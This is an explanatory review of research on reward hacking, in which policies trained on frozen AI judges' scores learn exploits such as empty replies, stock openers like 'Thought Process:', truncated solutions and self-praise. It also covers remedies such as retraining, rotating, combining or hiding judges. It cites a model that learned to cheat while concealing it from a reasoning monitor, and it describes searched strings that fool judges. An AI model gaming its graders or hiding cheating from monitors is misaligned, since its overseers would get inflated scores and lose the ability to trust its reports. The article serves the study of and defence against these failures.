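# Optimising against frozen AI judges in text, code and images, and whether retraining, rotating or hiding the judge helps

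## Frozen judges and what optimising against them means

Developers often train one AI model on the scores that a second model, the judge, gives to its outputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the model being trained ended up answering questions with little more than an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept marking these replies correct, even though it had been given the reference answer.

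The model in training is the policy, and the model that scores its output is the judge. A judge is frozen if its weights, prompt and criteria stay the same throughout training. Training against a frozen judge pushes the policy, over many small updates, towards whatever that judge scores highly. This is often better work, but it can also be work that a careful reader would reject. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would retrain the judge as the policy changes, others would hide it or swap it for another, and others would change how it judges.

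### Why developers use AI judges

A program can check some tasks exactly, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. An open question in medicine has no such check, because a good answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe at once, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Even when a reference answer exists, a matching rule can be too rigid for free-form replies.

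Training needs too much grading for people to do it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, a single run with a policy of only 1.5 billion parameters takes 76,800 verdicts. AI judges are cheaper than people, and Zhao and colleagues note that these judges often agree with people more than 80 percent of the time.

One of the two main kinds of judge is the reward model, which learns from people's preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train the model to give each answer a score, so that the difference between the two scores predicts the annotators' pick. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores.

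The other kind of judge is a language model with a prompt. The judge in the "Solution" run received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and returned YES or NO, which the training code converted to a reward of 1 or 0. A reference-free judge sees the question and the response but no reference answer. Some judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that they check one by one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

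Whether the judge is a reward model or a prompted model, the policy is optimised against a proxy for what people value. A reward model reduces many people's preferences to one number. A prompted judge is less direct still, because its scores reflect another model's approximation of what people value, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

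### Proxy scores, gold checks and exploits

The training judge is the judge whose scores train the policy, and its score is the proxy score. To find out whether quality really rose, researchers need a gold check, which is a measure they trust more than the proxy score. It can be the true answer, the result of running the code, human readers, or a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies. They are careful to call it a stronger reference and not the ground truth, and all gold checks deserve some of the same caution.

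An exploit is an output pattern that the training judge rewards and the gold check rejects. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns exploits, so that the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Some theorists use the term only when true quality falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. In these terms, a policy is hacking when its score gains come from the bias term and true quality has stopped improving.

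A judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs it accepts, depends heavily on which bad outputs one tries. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the "Solution" run, agrees closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Yet Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the bare word "Solution" as an answer to 88.6 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard school mathematics benchmark. A test on ordinary answers would miss this, because they hardly ever consist of that one word.

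### One training step in numbers

Much of the recent work trains policies with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer the policy could be expected to give. GRPO does without it: the policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of the group serves as the yardstick. Each answer gets an advantage,

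advantage = (its score − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion.

For example, a policy might produce eight answers to a hard mathematics problem. Seven are real but wrong attempts, and the judge gives each a score of 0. The eighth is the word "Solution", and the judge gives it 1. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so "Solution" gets about 2.65 and each real attempt gets about −0.38. The update therefore makes the policy slightly more likely to write "Solution" and slightly less likely to attempt the problem.

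For scores of 0 and 1 the general rule is short. If the judge accepts k answers out of G, each accepted answer gets √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)), which follows from the accounting that Bay and Yearick (2026) set out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For groups of eight:

| Accepted answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
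|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

On an easy prompt, where six real solutions also pass, the same exploit would be one of seven accepted answers and would get 0.38, a seventh of what it gets when it stands alone. Lyu and colleagues measured the gap in actual runs. Early in training their more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones, and an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard prompts. (They use a slightly different standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, which turns the 2.65 above into 2.47.)

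If the judge had also rejected "Solution", all eight scores would have been equal, every advantage would have been zero, and the prompt would have provided no training signal. So when the policy cannot yet solve a problem, one wrong verdict can provide all of the training signal from that problem.

Lopsided groups do not dominate training. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a prompt's total update is proportional to the standard deviation, which is largest when the group splits evenly. The lone exploit gets a big push because it is the only answer on the positive side of the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division by the standard deviation as a flaw, a "question-level difficulty bias", and a variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. This reduces the effect but does not remove it, since the lone exploit then gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an accepted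 answer in an evenly split group.

Many runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by comparing the two models' probability distributions. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, while Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty.

### How true quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens to true quality over a long optimisation. People had already noticed that too much optimisation against a reward model made outputs worse, but collecting human ratings at every point would have been too expensive. The researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of human raters, and counted whatever it preferred as better. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers,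 and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as the frozen judges.

They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against each small judge and recorded both scores along the way. They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose, then peaked, then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R, counted from its starting value, followed

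best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Both formulas are fitted to the data, not derived from theory, but the first, which the researchers chose using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

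Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters raised its starting quality but barely changed the distance at which quality peaked.

One of their sample questions was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers, according to a small judge, was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was a description of a tornado, which the judge scored almost four times as high and the gold model scored below the average of the starting policy. (With 30,000 answers to choose from, the judge picked one about a pothole, which the gold model liked even better than the sponge. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.)

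Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues point out that random error in the judge cannot explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the proxy score is their sum. Choosing high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The gold score still rises with the proxy score, and if the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. For the gold score to fall, the policy must have reached outputs unlike those the judge learned from, where the old link between features and quality no longer holds. For example, a judge that has learned "longer is better" from answers of moderate length will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of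 failure to account for most of the decline they saw.

The gold standard is itself a model, so the curve cannot show errors that the gold model makes about what people want. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall with open models instead of OpenAI's, and with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar shape with a prompted judge in place of a reward model. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers against rubrics, the policy's score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

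Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how high the peak can be. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase that gain by only about 40 percent. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so how well the rule applies to GRPO is still an open question.

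### How this differs from an attack

A judge that accepts the word "Solution" resembles a neural network fooled by an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The underlying weakness may well be the same, and Gao and colleagues call the two fields very closely related. But an attacker picks a target, knows that the input is bad, and tries variations until one gets through, whereas in ordinary training nobody is trying to fool the judge. The policy samples answers as usual, the judge rewards some of them by mistake, and the next update makes the rewarded answers more common. Repeating these steps searches for the judge's mistakes without anyone intending it, with 256 answers scored per step in the runs of Lyu and colleagues.

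This makes the search narrower than an attacker's. An attacker can submit any string, including strings no model would write, whereas training can only reward what the policy produces. A flaw therefore matters in proportion to its exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces the pattern that triggers it multiplied by how often the judge accepts that pattern. The damage goes further, however, because a rewarded exploit changes the policy's weights and so its answers to other prompts, while a successful attack affects only one verdict.

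A policy that deliberately manipulates its judge falls between the two. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could.

### Retraining, rotating, combining and hiding judges

Retraining means updating the judge on the policy's recent outputs, during training or between rounds of it. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, describes collecting new answers from the current policy, continuing to train the reward model on them with 10 percent of older data mixed in to preserve what it had learned, and then resuming the policy's training against the updated reward model.

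Rotation means that different training steps use different judges, or different parts of one judge's criteria. For example, in Rubric Dropout, a method that *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions, the judge leaves out a random subset of the rubric at every step.

An ensemble uses several judges at every step and combines their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose four of the models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The first method takes the mean, which is 2, so the one high score doubles the reward. The second takes the lowest score, which is 1. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The variance here is 4, so a penalty of half the variance reduces the score to 0.

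A judge can be hidden from the policy in two ways. In the first, developers keep the judge's prompt or rubric secret but still train the policy on its scores. Mahmoud and colleagues routinely train this way, giving the policy only the question and giving the rubric to the judge. In the second, developers keep the judge's scores out of training and use them only to monitor the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel is hidden in this second way, as is the answer checker that Lyu and colleagues ran alongside their training judges.

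## The competing views on how to stop policies exploiting a judge

Most researchers in this debate expect a policy to find a frozen judge's mistakes if training goes on long enough. They disagree about why those mistakes are so easy to exploit, and each of the five main remedies follows from a different answer.

### Keep the judge moving

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that training moves the policy's answers away from those a reward model learned from, which makes the scores easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues treat this drift as a key trigger of reward hacking. The natural remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's new outputs. *Cooper* (2025), which updates the two models together, argues that this removes exploits that would accumulate with a static judge.

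A similar argument applies to judges that follow a rubric. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubrics* that a fixed rubric suits the policy for only part of its training. Early on, the rubric is too strict and nearly every answer scores low. Later, most answers meet most of the criteria. In both cases the scores hardly differ, so GRPO either has little to learn from or magnifies trivial differences. Wang and colleagues warn of the same magnification in image generators.

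Ding and colleagues therefore train a second model to write new rubrics at every training step. Part of its reward is the spread of scores that a rubric produces, so a rubric that every answer passes earns nothing for that part. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a system that researches questions and writes up the results, also criticises static rubrics for not adapting when the policy finds new evidence or behaves in new ways. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the system keeps adding negative rules during training against exploits it has detected.

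Wang and colleagues make the broadest case for updating the judge and policy together, and give the clearest warning about doing so. They describe a progression from repeated rounds of preference learning, to language models that label the policy's fresh outputs, to single models that judge their own work. Each step needs less human labour but removes some of the outside check. They consider human preference data indispensable because a judge and policy that adapt too closely to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. They favour an adversarial version, in which the judge trains specifically against the policy's exploits. Even then, repairing the judge changes what the policy learns to do and may produce a better-hidden exploit. They cite a model that trained against a monitor of its written reasoning and learned to cheat without mentioning it in that reasoning.

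Ding and colleagues are less worried. Their main method rewards new rubrics for staying close to ones written in advance, but they also describe a version without that reward. This version measures whether a rubric helped the policy improve by scoring the improved answer with the same rubric, which is very close to the closed loop that Wang and colleagues warn about.

Retraining the judge also depends on a source of labels more reliable than the judge itself. The policy can earn rewards on as many new answers as its developers can sample, but the judge learns that one of those answers is an exploit only if the more reliable source labels it.

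### Vary or combine judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, attribute this exploitation to repetition: "A criterion rewarded identically at every step is a stable target." For example, a policy can open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Because generic criteria recur across prompts, the trick earns reward on almost all of them. The researchers propose leaving out random criteria at each step, an idea taken from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any single one.

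Dropout does not lower the trick's average reward. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and the trick satisfies one that the other answers miss. Under the full rubric, the trick adds 0.1 to the score. If the judge uses only five criteria, chosen at random, the trick adds 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which still averages 0.1. A better answer that satisfies five criteria the others miss leads by 0.5 under the full rubric. With dropout its lead still averages 0.5, and about four times in five it is 0.4 or 0.6. Dropout therefore makes the reward for satisfying a single extra criterion much less consistent than the reward for satisfying many. Yang and colleagues derive the general result (for scores before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) and call their explanation a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

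The case for ensembles is that judges have different flaws. Reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes, because the data do not determine how a model should score such inputs. If one judge overrates an odd answer by accident, another may well not, and taking the lowest score would avoid the inflated one. Yang and colleagues describe their method as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra calls to a judge.

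Both arguments fail when the criteria or judges share the same flaws. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, and each has an even chance of being dropped at each step, all three are dropped together in only one step in eight on average. Yang and colleagues therefore also test a version that drops similar criteria as a block. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which proposes an ensemble, concedes that the ensemble reduces the biases specific to each judge but not the ones they share. Its method also discards the answers on which the judges disagree most, which may include some where a single judge has correctly spotted a safety problem.

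### Keep a judge out of training

The simplest version of the argument for a hidden judge is in MacDermott's (2025) essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, which is about testing whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the aims its developers intended. In its example, only 10 percent of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned.

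Suppose the developers train on the test instead. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change. Passing is then no evidence of alignment, so the chance that the model is aligned is back at 10 percent. MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the same test and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

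For AI judges, the argument applies only if the judge's scores stay out of training; keeping its prompt secret is not enough. Yang and colleagues keep their stronger judge out of training partly because it costs twenty times as much as the training judge, and they use it only for periodic checks.

MacDermott accepts that the benefit of a hidden test depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Developers who repeatedly use the same hidden test to choose between training runs can also overfit to it, though in ordinary machine learning this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

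A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that holding a test back is always best. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example this gives 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds that a model that passes is aligned. Training on the test may reduce the first factor to 1 but may also raise the second. Even then, if training made two in three models aligned, the odds after a pass would be 2 to 1, which is better than holding the test back. Holding it back also wastes training runs. Only 18 in 100 of MacDermott's models pass, so developers would discard between four and five runs for each one they kept. The reply suggests using some tests in training and keeping others in reserve, and using up good tests on trial runs to find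 out which training methods to abandon.

### Change how the judge decides

A hidden judge or an ensemble is little use if every judge accepts the same wrong answers. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that reference-free judges share this weakness, because they can only assess whether an answer looks right. Training then favours wrong answers that look right, and other judges that rely on appearance will accept them too.

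Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing and half do not, and each of two judges accepts 90 percent of the convincing ones and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge alone accepts half of all the wrong answers. Requiring both to accept cuts this to 41 percent, rather than the 25 percent expected if their mistakes were unrelated, because the same answers tend to fool both judges. Once training has made all the wrong answers convincing, both judges accept 81 percent of them. Zhou proves more generally that if all the judges share one sense of plausibility, no voting rule in which an extra acceptance can only help an answer will reject the answers they all find plausible. Supporters of ensembles can reply that the judges may not share one sense of plausibility, as the proof assumes they do.

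Zhou's remedy is for the judge to solve the problem and commit to an answer before it uses the policy's. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

A judge that solves 93 percent of the problems can accept at most 7 percent of the wrong answers. If its false-positive rate is higher, its own answers must depend on the ones it is marking, even if it was prompted to solve the problems independently.

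The method needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, and essays and medical advice rarely have one. A judge weaker than the policy would also reject correct answers that it could not find itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) instead seeks independence through deterministic checks, which are ordinary code that runs alongside the judge and always gives the same result for the same input.

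### Keep the judge fixed but make it stronger

Developers can also limit how far the policy drifts from the kinds of answers the judge was trained on. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to budget this drift, including KL penalties and warning signs that training should stop. But a KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. Adopting a flattering tone, for instance, increases the penalty very little.

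This approach also involves improving the judge before training starts. *RubricArmor* does this for rubrics with a simulated attacker, which writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for at most seven rounds, after which the rubric stays fixed. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so it gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, an error the revised rubric catches.

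The argument for attacking the judge first is that this closes loopholes before any policy has learned to use them. *RubricArmor* objects to earlier methods that refine a rubric with whatever answers are available, because nobody wrote those answers to exploit it. A judge that learns from the policy's outputs can respond to an exploit only after the policy has produced it.

A stronger judge may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish a judge's misreadings of the rubric from omissions in the rubric itself. A better judge helps with misreadings, but a policy can still meet every listed criterion while its answers become less precise, less relevant or more long-winded. Even a perfect reading of the rubric will not reveal this. An attacker can find such omissions, but only those it looks for. Wang and colleagues compare chasing individual exploits to whack-a-mole and call it unsustainable.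 Tuning a judge on a few known cases can also give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt agreed with human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on 52 percent of the full set of 54.

### Which remedies go together

A hidden judge can be combined with all the other remedies, and most of them need one. For example, developers need a measure other than the proxy score to decide when to stop training. But good judges are scarce, and one that is added to an ensemble can no longer serve as an outside check. The same can happen with retraining. If developers use a hidden judge's verdicts as labels to retrain the training judge, the policy learns indirectly from the hidden judge.

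The remedies can be combined, since a judge that solves the problem first can also be frozen, retrained or used alongside other judges. Zhou combines two of them by also keeping an exact check of the final answer out of training. Wang and colleagues recommend continuous updating, ensembles and adversarial training together. A larger combination could use cheap judges for most answers, an archive of past exploits, and expensive checks on disputed answers and a random sample of the rest, though even the most expensive check would make some mistakes.

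The sharpest disagreement is over whether the training judge should change at all. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged but adds penalties for exploits as they appear during training. It reports that retraining the reward model on the same exploits did not prevent hacking, and that its own method cannot stop an exploit before it first appears.

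### Where the views part

The choice between these remedies depends largely on four questions that experiments can address.

1. Are exploits surface tricks or persuasive errors? *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's favourite terms. A new rule or a different judge might well catch that. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of the other kind, a solution that a strong judge accepted although its last step added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Every earlier step was correct, so the judge had to redo the sum to notice.

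2. Does a patched judge stay patched? Fixing a judge before training makes sense if it has a limited number of flaws that matter and an attacker can find most of them. If each repair sends the policy to another flaw, the judge has to keep changing, and the developers need a steady supply of trustworthy labels.

3. Do exploits carry over between judges? Rotation and ensembles work best if they do not. A hidden judge depends on this too, because one that falls for the same answers will report that all is well. The answer may vary with the exploit: two reward models could disagree about gibberish and both accept a well-written wrong answer.

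4. Can the judge check an answer without leaning on it? For a sum, the judge can work out its own result first, although Zhou found that merely telling it to recompute was not enough. For advice or an essay, where many different answers would be good, it is much less clear what an independent check would consist of.

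## What policies learn to write when a language model judges text

Policies trained on a language model's verdicts have learned exploits ranging from empty answers to invented rules that forbid answering. A person can easily spot the short ones. The stronger model that the researchers used as their gold-standard check also judged the most elaborate one favourably.

### Empty answers

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used GRPO to train a policy of 0.5 billion parameters on 500 problems from MATH. The frozen judge was Qwen3-30B, about sixty times as large, which was given the reference answer and replied yes or no. They ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds, and ten more times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Over the 20 runs, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs, 88 percent of which were empty. In a couple of hundred others, the policy wrote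 fragments of chat formatting, such as the stock line that tells a model it is a helpful assistant.

The number of wrong outputs the judge accepted varied widely between runs. Li and colleagues call a run collapsed if the judge accepts at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. The MATH runs averaged 655 accepted wrong outputs, with a standard deviation almost twice as large, so a few runs must account for most of the total.

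An empty answer, like the lone "Solution" in the earlier example, helps a policy most when it can rarely answer correctly. Only about 15 percent of this policy's outputs were right, so an accepted blank often competed with few correct answers. In three runs on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the same judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs. About 85 percent of the outputs it accepted were correct, compared with about half for the smaller policy.

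The exploit was different when the judge was general-verifier, a specialised checker. All five runs collapsed, but the policy wrote solutions that broke off before reaching an answer rather than empty outputs. The verifier made up the missing answer and approved it.

### Openers and punctuation

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a similar outcome with a larger policy. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). The policy drifted sharply from its starting point despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

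Given 5,000 new questions, the finished policy answered 94 percent of them with the two words "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar openers made up another 2 percent. The judge marked about 90 percent of these replies correct.

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues assembled ten replies with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the whole answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects. Every judge had the reference answer.

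| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one reply on one test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the training judge) | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
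| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1 | 11.5 |

All of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is not a guide to current models. It does show that a judge's acceptance rate can vary widely with the question set and the reply. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 percent of the MATH problems, but to none of the questions in one of the broader sets. On problems from a high-school olympiad qualifier, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time and "Solution" 0.1 percent of the time. An average therefore reveals little about a judge, since a policy needs only one reply that the judge accepts on the questions used in training.

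The Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but the larger 32- and 72-billion models accepted far more empty replies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, rather than the policy's reply, with the reference answer. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

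If that is right, a judge that cannot see the question should be harder to fool, because it has nothing to solve. Without the question, the 72-billion judge's average rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On one of the broader sets it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so the explanation may hold mainly for mathematics. (Retraining helped too: a judge that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on contentless openers accepted almost none of the ten replies.)

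Huang and colleagues (2025) reported similar failures at about the same time. According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang's study found that empty symbols and nonsense could fool model-based checkers of mathematics, but it tested only small models. The study also used GPT-4o as the gold standard, which is a weakness because GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6 percent of the GSM8K problems.

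### Strings that researchers searched for

A policy arrived at the string "Thought Process:" during training, without anyone looking for it. Researchers have found many other strings by searching for them, and these are better evidence of the judge's weaknesses than of what a policy will write.

Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for those closest in meaning to their English openers. GPT-4o accepted one reworded opener on half of the GSM8K problems. Small changes in wording made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6 percent of the problems but "The solution" on only 7.6 percent.

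Li and colleagues started without any examples of strings that fool a judge. Their program uses the judge's own model to predict how a solution might begin, keeps the likeliest continuations at each step, and tests which of them turn a "no" into a "yes". The resulting strings are at most seven tokens long and fairly likely under a language model, whereas older attack methods produce strings that no policy would plausibly write. The researchers tested the strings on six general-purpose judges and four test sets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string worked on more than 90 percent of the problems where the judge had otherwise correctly answered "no".

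That measure favours the attacker, since a problem counts as a success if any string in the pool works, and one pool held 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was about 30 percent. The strings were much less effective when the researchers added them to the end of a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. The success rate was then highest on Omni-Judge, at 58 percent, and was at most 23 percent on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

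Some judges are fooled mainly by special formatting, which developers can strip out before the judge sees the response. When Li and colleagues discarded every string with unusual symbols, role labels or words associated with verdicts, the false-positive rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4 to 1.4 percent. On Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent, because ordinary words also fooled that judge.

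Reward models have the same kind of weakness. Li and colleagues tested strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The reward model normally gave 37.7 percent of a set of poor answers a score of 4 or higher. With the strings, that share averaged 80.9 percent. The test covered only one reward model and a small sample, but the strings came from a search against yes-or-no verdicts, so the flaw is not limited to judges that give such verdicts.

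The searches predicted training outcomes poorly. Omni-Judge accepted at least one searched string on more than 96 percent of the problems in each of the three mathematics sets. Yet when Li and colleagues trained their small policy against it, the policy never found those strings and the run did not collapse. General-verifier accepted searched strings on fewer than 4 percent of problems, but every training run against it collapsed because the policy found truncated solutions instead. Both results fit the idea of exposure, that a flaw does no harm unless the policy triggers it, however severe it looks in a test.

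Static tests can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted a blank space on about half of the MATH problems. Li and colleagues tried the same ten replies on Omni-Judge and found that it accepted almost none of them. Neither paper explains the gap, which may come from differences in how the teams formatted the judge's input. If so, a false-positive rate applies to a judge and its prompt together.

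### Planted preferences

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a test environment in which the researchers plant one known bias at a time. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the first judge's score separately.

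One study tested four biases: towards certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular output format, and answers that praise themselves. It planted each bias in two tasks, general instruction-following and health questions, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in all eight settings. It dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the total score had diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

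| Planted bias | Start of hacking, instruction-following (step) | Start of hacking, health questions (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| Output format | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Too little exposure probably explains the two failures as well. A blessing is an odd addition to an instruction-following task, and the format was rare in health answers, so the policy may hardly ever have produced the feature that earned the bonus. The researchers suggest that longer training might have changed this.

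Self-praise came late in both tasks even though it earned the same bonus as the other biases. The researchers compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds of self-praise in successful answers were only a little over half those in unsuccessful ones, while for the other exploited biases the odds were roughly equal. Training reinforces features that tend to accompany good answers along with the answers themselves, but self-praise could spread only through its bonus. Within each task, the order in which hacking began matched these odds exactly, though there were only three biases per task.

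Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except with the format bias. The researchers think that format was hard for a small model to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, it succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three features. Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 changed when hacking began but had little effect on how fast it then spread.

The exploits lowered the policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. The damage barely showed on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of answers. After instruction-following training, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 there and the cleanly trained one 8.5, although the self-praising policy was almost ten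 points worse on an instruction-following benchmark. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

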